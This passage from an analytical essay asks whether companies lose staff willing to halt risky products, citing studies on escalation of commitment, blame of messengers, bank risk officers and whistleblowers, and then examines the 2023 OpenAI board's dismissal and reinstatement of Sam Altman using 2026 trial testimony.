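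Groups also misjudge leaders after choosing them. *The Illusion of Leadership* describes an experiment in which groups had to coordinate their choices. Small groups usually manage this and large ones usually fail, whoever is in charge. The subjects still credited the leaders of small groups for their success and blamed the leaders of large groups for their failure. In a booming market, this mistake would benefit any chief executive, including one who has just halted a model. It would hurt the same person if the halt coincided with a fall in demand. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect that how a leader fares after halting a system depends partly on timing.

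### Leaders who persist and leaders who change course

Barry Staw and Jerry Ross tested in 1980 whether people think better of a leader who sticks to a plan. Practising managers, business students and psychology students read about an administrator dealing with a problem. In some versions, the administrator kept to one policy through a series of bad results. In others, the administrator dropped a policy when it didn't work and tried another. The story ended in either success or failure.

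The subjects gave the highest ratings to the administrator who persisted and finally succeeded, higher than the separate effects of persistence and success would predict. Staw and Ross called this a hero effect. Managers valued consistency most and psychology students least, which suggests that people learn the preference at work. This pattern also makes the result less likely to be a quirk of student subjects.

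Someone who presses on with a launch despite warnings and sees nothing go wrong closely resembles the hero in this experiment, while someone who withdraws the model resembles the administrator who kept changing policy. The comparison is imperfect because that administrator was always trying to solve the same problem, whereas a halt leaves a company without a product for a time. The ratings are also opinions about a stranger in a short story, whereas a board knows its chief executive and may understand why the plan changed.

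### Stopping a product that has failed

Leaders also judge their own projects, and they tend to keep failing ones going. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a manager investing a company's money. Some made the first investment, and others took over after someone else had made it. When the investment went badly, the students who had chosen it put the most additional money into it. Staw's 1981 review of later research, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, points out that people who suffer a setback can often hope to recover the loss by committing even more, and so end up in a cycle of growing commitment.

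Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments with senior executives, who had to decide whether to withdraw a new product after its launch had failed. The executives showed a strong bias towards keeping it. The experiments then tried five ways of reducing the bias:

| What changed | Effect on commitment to the failing product |
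|---|---|
| Better information | Little reduction |
| Executives committed at launch to a stopping rule they wrote themselves | Little reduction |
| Executives committed in advance to a stopping rule that was already set | Among the largest reductions |
| A new person took the decision | Marginally larger still |

None of the methods removed the bias completely. The contrast between the two rules raises a concern about safety frameworks, because AI companies write their own.

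Replacing an executive is usually a sign that halt-willing people might be losing authority, but in this experiment a new decision-maker made a halt more likely, which complicates the claim. A chief executive who approved a model may be the worst person to decide whether to withdraw it, and a successor might do so more readily. But companies don't choose successors at random. A board that replaces a chief executive for being slow will look for somebody faster, whereas the newcomers in the experiment weren't told to move faster.

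It also matters why newcomers stop more readily. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, distinguish three possible reasons why managers persist. A manager who publicly backed the launch may understand the bad news but carry on anyway, for example to avoid losing face. Backing the launch may instead distort how the manager interprets the news. Or the manager may persist because they believed in the product at the start, whether or not they had any part in the launch.

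To tell these apart, they ran an experiment with managers that varied how involved each was in the launch decision, how promising the product first looked, and how badly it then did. They measured the managers' beliefs before and after the bad news and fitted a model of how those beliefs changed. For one factor, such as the product's market share, the model is:

b₂ = α₁n + α₂b₁ + α₃s₁

- b₂ is what the manager believes about the factor after the bad news.
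- n is the new information about it.
- b₁ is what the manager believed about it at launch.
- s₁ is the manager's overall opinion of the project at launch.
- α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the weights the manager gives to each.

A manager who updates correctly weighs new information against the old belief by how reliable each is. The manager's overall opinion of the project should get no extra weight, because enthusiasm for a product is not evidence about its market share. In an invented example, a manager expected a 20% share, and new data put it at 10%. If both figures are equally reliable, the manager should now expect 15%. If leftover enthusiasm adds three points, the manager expects 18% and keeps a product that should be dropped if its share is below 16%.

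In the model, managers can also misjudge how much each factor matters. Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest that when news about a factor is bad, managers may decide that the factor was less important than they thought. Similarly, a manager could respond to a poor safety test result by concluding that the test measures little. Because tests can be faulty, the manager would sometimes be right, so colleagues would struggle to tell good judgement from bias.

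The experiment found that the third reason was the main one. Managers persisted because they clung to their early optimism, whether or not they had taken part in the launch decision, so a new decision-maker who shares that optimism would persist too. At a frontier developer, somebody promoted from the team that built the model, or recruited because they admired it, may hold the same beliefs as the person they replace. An outsider with doubts would test the product better, but Schneider's theory of attraction and attrition predicts that such people will seldom apply.

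By 2017, it was a standard finding that people who made the first decision on a project persist with it more, and the usual recommendation was to bring in a new decision-maker. *Counterintuitive Escalation of Commitment Results in Real Options Contexts* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) questions that advice for real options, projects in which an early investment buys the right to decide later whether to continue. Developing a frontier model resembles this, because a company can pay for a first stage of training, test the result, and then decide whether to go on. Replacing the decision-maker may therefore not work there as it did in the 1997 product launch experiments.

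Two other findings suggest AI projects could be especially hard to stop. Schmidt and Calantone (1998), whom Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite, found that managers put more money into an innovative product than into an ordinary one, even when the financial figures were equally bad. In a series of experiments that Boehne and Paese (2002) recount, people were much more willing to keep investing in a project when it was nearly complete, while the amount already spent had almost no effect.

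Finishing a nearly complete project can make sense even if starting it did not. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will earn only $60 million. Nobody should start it, but once $90 million has been spent, it makes sense to spend the last $10 million to earn $60 million. Similarly, a training run that is 90% complete costs little to finish, but most of the danger comes from the finished model. Someone who proposes a halt at that point is arguing against both the psychological pull to finish and the company's financial interests.

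The biggest difference between these experiments and safety halts is that stopping was the better choice for the company in the experiments, so managers who carried on were making a mistake. A halt on safety grounds may be a bad choice for the company. Managers who cling to products that lose money will probably be even more reluctant to give up one that makes money, but this is an inference, since the executives never faced a profitable but dangerous product. The experiments also recorded decisions without following people's careers, so they bear on the first part of the claim more than the second. They suggest that many people in charge would fail to halt, including some who had expected to halt.

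### How people treat the bearer of bad news

The person who recommends a halt often does not make the decision. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people see those who bring them bad news. In one, described by Paterson (2020), a researcher drew a slip of paper from a hat to determine whether the participant had won $2, and a second person announced the result. Participants who lost liked the messenger less, even though the messenger had no influence over the draw.

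Participants disliked the messenger who brought bad news, but not bystanders. This dislike also differed from the reaction to information that people merely disagree with. John and colleagues trace it partly to people's wish to make sense of chance events. Bad news increased that wish, and increasing it separately made people dislike messengers more. Participants who disliked the messenger also tended to believe the messenger had bad motives.

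People disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, so a safety team that publishes its test results every week might be disliked less for a warning than one that speaks up only the day before a launch. People also disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant well, so colleagues who trust a researcher's motives may forgive a warning that they would resent from a stranger. This could favor long-serving staff over new recruits and anyone whom colleagues suspect of wanting to slow the company on principle.

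Unlike the person announcing the draw, a safety researcher chose what to test and how to interpret the result, and is often asking for something, such as a delay. Colleagues may then be angry about the request as well as the news, which could make the penalty larger. But they may also value the warning, because the problem can still be fixed, unlike the outcome of a lottery. The experiments measured how much people liked the messenger but did not test whether they would demote that person, and managers sometimes promote people they don't like.

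### What carries over to an AI company

The stakes in the laboratory were small, from $2 for a draw to $75 for a representative's fee, while employees of frontier developers may own shares worth far more. In the Chicago experiment, exaggeration grew with the fee, so there is no reason to think that larger stakes would reduce it. But companies check candidates much more thoroughly than a group can in five minutes, by interviewing them, calling former colleagues and looking at past work. These checks should reduce the advantage of overconfidence, at least in skills that leave a record, such as engineering.

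The experiments on persistence compressed years of a product's life into a few pages, and the messenger delivered a single piece of news. A real colleague gives many warnings over time. If most turn out to be justified, the colleague gains a good reputation, and people may want their opinion. If none of the feared harms occurs, a small dislike repeated over several years might keep them from being promoted. No experiment described here lasted long enough to show which effect is stronger.

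The 1997 experiments used senior executives and the 2006 experiment used managers, so the subjects are less of a problem than critics of laboratory studies often suppose. But few of them would have been machine-learning researchers, who may weigh a failed test differently from people trained in marketing.

The experiments provide the least evidence about competition, the factor that matters most to the claim. In the product experiments, competitors appeared only as figures in a market forecast, if at all. The Chicago groups competed with one another, but every group had four rivals, so it is unclear whether they would have chosen differently without any. A closer test of the claim would let groups elect a leader who could stop a profitable task that might harm everyone, and would give the profits to a rival group if the leader stopped. Researchers could run the experiment with and without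 the rival and see whether groups voted out leaders who had stopped. The losses from stopping would need to be small enough for the group to survive, since the claim is about leaders who lose their positions while their companies are still doing well.

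## Statistical evidence from banks and from corporate whistleblowers

Unlike the experiments, banks have real competitors, large sums of money at stake and records covering more than a decade. They also employ people whose job is to stop colleagues from taking too much risk. A chief risk officer who refuses a profitable deal is in roughly the same position as someone at a frontier developer who wants to hold back a model. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed which banks had taken too much risk, so researchers can compare the standing of risk officers before the crisis with how their banks fared.

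### The standing of risk officers before the crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. They read the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 and recorded six facts for each year:

| Part of the index | Average over all companies and years |
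|---|---|
| The company has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 80.6% |
| The chief risk officer is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| The chief risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The chief risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
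| The risk committee meets more often than the average for that year | 43.9% |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six measures into a single index using principal component analysis, which picks the weights so that one number captures as much as possible of the variation in all six. The pay ratio is the weakest part because companies only have to publish the pay of their five best-paid executives. For most risk officers, the researchers assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest salary. The true figure was probably lower, and they argue that overestimating it makes an effect harder to find.

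The index rose before the crisis, which counts against the simplest version of the claim. These companies were competing with one another throughout, so if competition had steadily taken authority away from risk officers, the index should have fallen. In 1994, 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. The share of companies with a risk officer among the five best-paid executives rose from 11.1% in 1994 to 43.5% in 2009.

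However, the index mostly measures formal authority. Ellul and Yerramilli consider the possibility that banks appointed risk managers to satisfy their supervisors while traders and senior executives kept the real power. But if that were the full explanation, the index would be unrelated to how much risk a bank took.

### How banks with strong risk officers fared

The main measure of risk is tail risk, the average daily loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). The average across all the banks and years was 4.7%.

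Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the index went with 10.6% lower tail risk and a return on assets 89% above the sample average for those two years. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of these effects, because the comparison covers only a crisis and can't account for every difference between companies. From 1995 to 2010, the same increase went with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the method.

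Outside the crisis years, the index had no relationship with share returns, so investors apparently neither penalised nor rewarded companies for having strong risk officers. This matters for the third part of the claim, because a risk officer who lost their post in 2005 would have lost it when investors were not penalising caution. However, share returns are an imperfect guide to market pressure, since a cautious bank can give its shareholders a normal return while losing business to faster-growing rivals.

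It is harder to tell whether strong risk officers caused the better results. A conservative bank might take fewer risks and also give its risk officer a high rank, in which case the index would only reflect the bank's caution. Or a bank planning to take large risks might hire a strong risk officer to control them, which would hide some of the officer's effect.

Ellul and Yerramilli used the Russian debt crisis of 1998 to test whether banks choose their controls to suit their risks or have a lasting character. A bank that matches its controls to its risks should have strengthened its controls after heavy losses. But the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 scored lower on the index of risk controls in the following years, and they didn't raise their scores by more than the others did. This fits the idea of a lasting character better.

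They also tried to isolate changes in the index that did not come from a bank's own preferences. For each company, they took the average increase in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other companies of similar size and used it to predict that company's later index. A higher predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk. The result also held when they compared each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference in character between companies. They conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot entirely explain the results, but they think such changes matter and are very hard to separate from the effect of the controls.

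In an additional test that split the index, the risk officer's relative pay accounted mainly for the higher return on assets during the crisis. The lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns came mainly from the board's risk committee. So a risk officer's standing may matter less than whether directors with financial experience meet often enough to use what the officer tells them.

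The study also examined positions without tracking the people who held them. A company could replace a stubborn risk officer with a compliant one on the same salary without changing its index.

### Companies that remain risky under new leaders

Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, found that differences in risk between financial companies last for many years. They studied the pay of the top five executives at American financial companies from 1992 to 2008. Some companies consistently paid more than others, even after adjusting for size and type of business. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Countrywide and AIG were among those with high pay, and Wells Fargo was among those with low or moderate pay. Risk was similarly stable, and a company's risk in the year it went public helped predict its risk much later.

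Many people blamed high pay for the risk-taking. Cheng and colleagues argue that the causation could run the other way, with risky companies having to pay more. In their model, a manager's expected total pay is:

T = ū + c(a) + (γ/2)β²σ²

- ū is what the manager could get elsewhere.
- c(a) is compensation for the effort a that the job demands.
- γ is how much the manager dislikes risk.
- β is the manager's ownership stake in the company.
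- σ² is the variance of the company's results.

The last term compensates managers for bearing risk. If managers at two companies hold the same stake, but one company's results have twice the standard deviation, the term is four times as large at that company. In the data, ownership stakes did not depend much on risk, and riskier companies paid more. Institutional investors, such as large fund managers, also owned larger shares of the riskier, higher-paying companies, and the usual indicators of managers who are hard to remove did not explain the pattern. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that shareholders wanted the risk.

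If they are right, a risk officer at a company like Bear Stearns was opposing the owners as well as the traders, and a board acting for the owners would have had little reason to protect the officer. But the same evidence fits poorly with the claim that competition gradually changes companies from within. Companies that were risky from the start and stayed risky may not have lost any people willing to call a halt, because few may ever have joined, as Schneider's theory of attraction would predict.

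*This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) compares how American banks performed in the crises of 1998 and 2007–08. Each percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998 went with an additional annualized loss of 0.66 points between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose 1998 returns were one standard deviation lower were 5 percentage points more likely to fail in the later crisis, compared with an average probability of 7.5%. Executives nevertheless said they had learned from 1998. A few months before Lehman collapsed in 2008, its chief executive said the bank had learned "a ton" from that crisis.

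The pattern held whether or not a bank had the same chief executive in both crises. In the experiments on failing products, a new decision-maker made it easier to stop, but a new chief executive apparently did not make a bank much safer. Perhaps boards chose successors who resembled the previous leaders. Or the business itself, with its heavy borrowing and short-term funding, may have exposed a bank to the same risks under any chief executive. If so, who held authority would matter less, and selection among staff would explain less than the claim suggests.

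Fahlenbrach and colleagues also found that the banks that did badly in both crises had grown faster than other banks in the three years before each one. Riskier banks were therefore gaining ground on safer ones, which is the between-firm selection that the Price equation separates out. The sample may understate this effect because it includes only banks that existed in both 1998 and 2006, so it would omit a cautious bank that a faster-growing rival bought in between.

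### Lehman Brothers and HBOS

Madelyn Antoncic ran risk management at Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank, for five years, and *Risk* magazine named her its risk manager of the year in 2006. She had reportedly warned the chief executive, Richard Fuld, that the bank was too risky.

Lehman limited the size of any single transaction. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, told the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that management decided in late 2006 to disregard the limit because it had cost the bank profitable deals. Lehman then closed dozens of deals far above the limit. By the summer of 2007, some executives worried that the bank could not fund everything it had promised. One of them, Ian Lowitt, said this was the reason for having limits, since markets "do seize up".

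That December, Antoncic moved to a financial market policy post, and the finance chief, Chris O'Meara, took over risk management (RTTNews' *Lehman Shifts CFO Chris O'Meara To Head Global Risk Management* (2007)). Lehman presented the move as one of three appointments. In June 2008 the bank announced its first quarterly loss since going public 14 years earlier (*Lehman removes president and CFO as share plunge continues*). Three days later it removed its president, Joseph Gregory, and O'Meara's successor as finance chief, Erin Callan (the Los Angeles Times' *Lehman Bros. axes two top executives* (2008)). Lowitt succeeded Callan, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September.

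The order of events fits the third part of the claim. Antoncic lost her post about six months before other executives lost theirs over heavy losses. According to Valukas, management had weakened the controls a year before she lost it, while she was still head of risk. An index of rank and pay could not have recorded that change. The commercial motive for setting the limit aside is also unusually well documented. But Valukas's testimony about the limit doesn't establish why Lehman moved Antoncic, and the mortgage market was already in trouble by December 2007, so competition was not the only pressure on the bank.

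At the British bank HBOS, the two events were about four years apart. Paul Moore, the head of group regulatory risk, was responsible for overseeing whether executives complied with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator. He reported to the finance chief, according to his memorandum in Kamakura's *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure*. Moore says the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, dismissed him in November 2004 after he told the board and its audit committee that the bank's business model was fundamentally flawed. Crosby denied dismissing him and told a parliamentary commission that Moore's role had "become redundant" in a routine restructuring, The Herald reported.

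In 2005, the accounting firm KPMG investigated and concluded that Moore had lost his job because of personality clashes (Crump (2012), in *KPMG faces FRC investigation over HBOS work*). KPMG did not attribute his removal to his being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions", according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. Moore was a former KPMG partner, but KPMG was also the bank's auditor, and he later told the Sunday Herald that it should not have examined his allegations. Reports differ on whether the bank or the regulator commissioned the investigation.

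Two official findings support Moore's concerns about HBOS but don't settle why he lost his job. The FSA had known about weaknesses in the group's risk management since the end of 2002, and in December 2004, at almost exactly the time Moore lost his post, it found that the risk staff still lacked enough influence over the business. In 2013, after HBOS had needed a government rescue and Lloyds had taken it over, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards blamed a "colossal failure" by senior management and the board (UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management and the Board"* (2013)). The commission estimated that losses in three of the bank's divisions would have made it insolvent whatever its funding. Moore was right to worry, but he could still have lost his job over a clash of personalities. The two explanations are hard to separate because someone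 who keeps objecting is likely to annoy colleagues. Outsiders have similar difficulty explaining why OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in October 2026.

Journalists and investigators looked closely at Antoncic and Moore because their banks collapsed. Hardly anyone looks for the risk officers who lost their posts at banks that survived, or those who repeatedly said no and were promoted. These two cases can show how a risk officer might lose authority before the market reacts, but not how often it happens.

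### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies. The sample came from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004, limited to companies with assets of at least $750 million and excluding cases that a judge dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought each fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of the cases that someone outside the company's management and board had exposed, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission.

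The most quoted result is that 82% of employee whistleblowers suffered for blowing the whistle. That figure covers people who said that the company had fired them, that they had resigned under pressure, or that their responsibilities had changed significantly. People who cite the number often leave out the third group. For example, Whistleblower Network News' *Survey Says…Whistleblowers Are The Best at Finding Corporate Fraud* (2008) reported that 82% had been forced out or had quit under duress.

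The 82% figure also covers only employees whose names became public. The paper lists 17 such cases, 14 of which meet the definition, and 10 more in which the employee stayed anonymous. If all 10 anonymous employees kept their posts, the true share is 14 out of 27, or 52%. If none did, it is 24 out of 27, or 89%. People presumably stay anonymous because it protects them, so the true share is probably below 82%.

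The individual cases vary more than the percentage alone shows. The 82% includes Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, but he was also sentenced to 27 months in prison, so exposing the fraud was hardly the only reason he lost his job. It also includes Carl Vogel, the chief executive of ICG, who resigned soon after forcing the company to disclose its problems and became chief executive of another company within a year. It excludes William Kerley, the finance chief of JDN Realty, who won $2.3 million after suing for wrongful dismissal. Several other whistleblowers said they could not find another job, and one moved between five towns in ten years.

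The order of events is often unclear as well. In 29% of the cases with a named employee, the employee sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for raising the problem internally or the employee had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. The claim requires that the employee objected before losing the job.

There is also no comparison group for employees. A company caught in a large fraud often cuts staff or goes bankrupt, so some of the 14 would have lost their jobs anyway. For the other professions, Dyck and colleagues did make comparisons:

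| Who exposed the fraud | What happened to them | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Audit firms | 50% lost the company as a client | 5.2% at all large companies; 14.7% at fraud companies where an outsider exposed the fraud |
| Share analysts with a top ranking | 22% lost it within two years | 50% of top-ranked analysts covering the same companies |
| Journalists | 18% had a better job a year later and none had a worse one | 10% better and 12% worse among similar colleagues |
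| Employees, named cases only | 82% lost their posts or had their responsibilities changed | None |

The groups are small (16 audit firms, 20 analysts and 17 journalists), and the analysts' advantage is statistically significant only after adjusting for experience and company. Half of the analysts who exposed a fraud already had a top ranking, compared with a tenth of other analysts, so they may have felt safe enough to speak.

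Journalists and analysts who exposed a company fared no worse than their peers, and they work for someone other than that company. Auditors are paid by the company they expose, and half of them lost it as a client. An outside evaluator that relies on a frontier developer for fees or model access is in a similar position to the auditors.

Exposing a fraud is probably harder than ordering a halt in some ways and easier in others. A whistleblower usually goes outside the company to report something illegal, which colleagues may see as a betrayal. An executive who wants a halt argues inside the company about something legal, as Moore did, and colleagues may resent that less. But the whistleblower can point to a broken law and sometimes earn a reward. In the United States, someone who reports a fraud against the government can collect between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed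 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government is a major customer, compared with 14% in other industries. Nobody offers a comparable reward for withholding a product that would have caused harm.

### Early losses and late rewards

The bank studies and the whistleblower study are consistent with each other if cautious people lose their jobs before their caution benefits their companies. A company that values its risk staff does better in a crisis, but in most years its share returns show no benefit, and the people who say no can annoy their colleagues in any year.

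The two crises in these studies were about nine years apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a risk officer who regularly blocks deals has a 15% chance of losing the post each year, while a more accommodating one has a 5% chance. After nine years, the first officer has a 23% chance of still being in place, and the second has a 63% chance. Most of the officers who would have been right about the crisis would be gone by the time it came, even though their banks might have looked healthy throughout.

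None of these studies measured those two rates. The company filings that Ellul and Yerramilli used would show when a new person became chief risk officer, but not which deals the previous officer had refused.

The later reward may also be smaller for AI companies, because a bank that refuses bad loans avoids its own losses, while many halts of AI systems would mainly protect people outside the company.

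## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

Moore and Antoncic worked for the chief executives they had warned, but at OpenAI the people with doubts about the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the board and had the legal power to remove him. They did so on 17 November 2023. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. The board never tried to halt an AI system, although the episode looks like the clearest example of an AI company shedding people who put safety first.

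Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the organisation's charitable mission. Lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath in October 2025, and the trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. In May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether Altman had deceived his board.

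Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, now run their own AI companies. But Sutskever also had a financial reason to protect OpenAI, since he estimated his remaining stake at about $7 billion (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026), and he still gave evidence against its chief executive. The judge made it clear early on that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI (WSOC-TV, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*), so witnesses may have said less about safety.

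The other main source is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker*. Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague of Altman's, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled a for-profit business in which Microsoft, other investors and employees held stakes. The investors' returns were capped, and they had no vote on who sat on the board.

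David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit, unlike an ordinary company, has no owners, and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. If they conclude that the chief executive isn't advancing the mission, they may dismiss him (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On paper, OpenAI's directors could have stopped a profitable product without answering to shareholders.

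Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, told the court that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this arrangement because its design allowed the organisation to resist pressure from investors. She said the arrangement also required the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. The outside directors worked part-time and depended on the chief executive for most of what they knew. Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI every day, remembered seeing McCauley there about as often as the board met.

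### How a majority formed

Under OpenAI's bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove any other director by written consent, without a formal meeting or advance warning. At the start of 2023 there were nine directors, so removal took five votes. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, another investor; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors. The independent directors were McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, strategy director at a research centre on technology and security.

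Four votes were now a majority of the six-member board. Four would also have been a majority of seven directors but not of eight, so at least two of the three departures were needed for four votes to be enough. The independent directors had only three votes and could not reach a majority without one of the executives.

Sutskever was that executive. In a copy of his testimony posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, though he objected to the word "planning" because removal hadn't been feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He recalled that the departing directors had left for different reasons, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone arranged the departures. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had discussed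 removing Altman with Murati "for a long time".

The majority could easily have disappeared again. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board and at one point supported the idea. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the board would have split three against three. Toner stayed, and within weeks Sutskever voted with her to dismiss Altman.

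### The directors' reasons

The board's public statement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Toner, a board member at the time, later testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley, another member, described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's own senior leaders. She also said the board was hearing that others at the company had begun to copy the dishonesty.

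Toner gave examples in May 2024, saying that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had complained to the board of psychological abuse and supplied screenshots.

The longest statement of the case against Altman was a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote at the independent directors' request. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". He believed the right response was to dismiss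 Altman, and he wrote a similar memo about Brockman. *The New Yorker* described a dossier of about 70 pages by Sutskever and others, which probably covers a different set of documents.

Farrow and Marantz also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. They called the collected allegations "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026).

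Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, including her own written review of Altman. Much of the memo is about how Altman managed people. One section alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati for giving him feedback. Sutskever also complained that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, then the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's conditions for staying, which included running all of OpenAI's research and having Brockman fired.

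When questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, Sutskever admitted that he had checked very little of this. The memo said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he never asked Lightcap. He also hadn't spoken to several other people the memo named as witnesses, explaining that "it didn't occur to me". He told Eddy that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

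One allegation in the memo was that Altman had lied to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the company's main model, had to go through OpenAI's internal safety board, which reviewed new models before release. He allegedly said that Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought the review unnecessary. Sutskever conceded that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

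Murati's evidence on this point is stronger because Altman had spoken to her directly. In her video deposition, she said he had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When asked if he was telling the truth, she said "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. Assuming the allegation was true, Schizer said that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

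Altman disputed all this. On the witness stand he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to The Mendocino Voice, when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had sworn that Altman lied to them or misled them, Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree.

### How far safety was the cause

Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, became OpenAI's interim chief executive on 19 November. He said publicly that he had the board's support for selling OpenAI's products, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

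Shear had talked to the directors and taken no part in the quarrel, so his statement deserves some weight. It also agrees with later evidence. Murati testified that her own problems with Altman were "very much around management", as Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reported. According to OpenAI's summary, a 2024 review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the decision arose from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

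Shear had only just started, though, and had yet to begin the investigation he had promised into the dismissal. He was also trying to calm employees who were threatening to leave, so he had a reason to play down any conflict. His statement also ruled out only a specific disagreement about safety. The board could have had no such disagreement with its chief executive and still believed that he misinformed it about safety procedures, which is roughly what Toner alleged.

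McCauley told the court that the directors doubted whether they were really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". According to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, Sutskever complained that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was set up to build). So the directors seem to have cared about safety mainly as a reason for needing a chief executive they could believe. A board cannot block a release it learns of only afterwards, so on this reading the dismissal was partly an attempt to make the board's legal power usable.

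On 22 November some press reports linked the dismissal to Q*, an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning, and said that staff had warned the board about it shortly beforehand. If the board had acted to stop Q*, the dismissal would have been close to an example of halting an AI system. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have all explained their reasons under oath, and the pattern of dishonesty they described goes back well before the reported warning.

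### A dismissal, not a halt

The board removed Sam Altman as chief executive but did not stop OpenAI's training runs or withdraw GPT-4 Turbo, which he had announced at a developer conference earlier that month. Emmett Shear, whom the board chose as interim chief executive, wanted to keep selling the models.

The case is limited as evidence because the directors never had to decide on a costly halt. They lost their seats after dismissing a popular chief executive at a few minutes' notice and explaining the decision badly. They might have faced a similar revolt if they had dismissed him in the same way for a reason unrelated to safety, such as his expenses.

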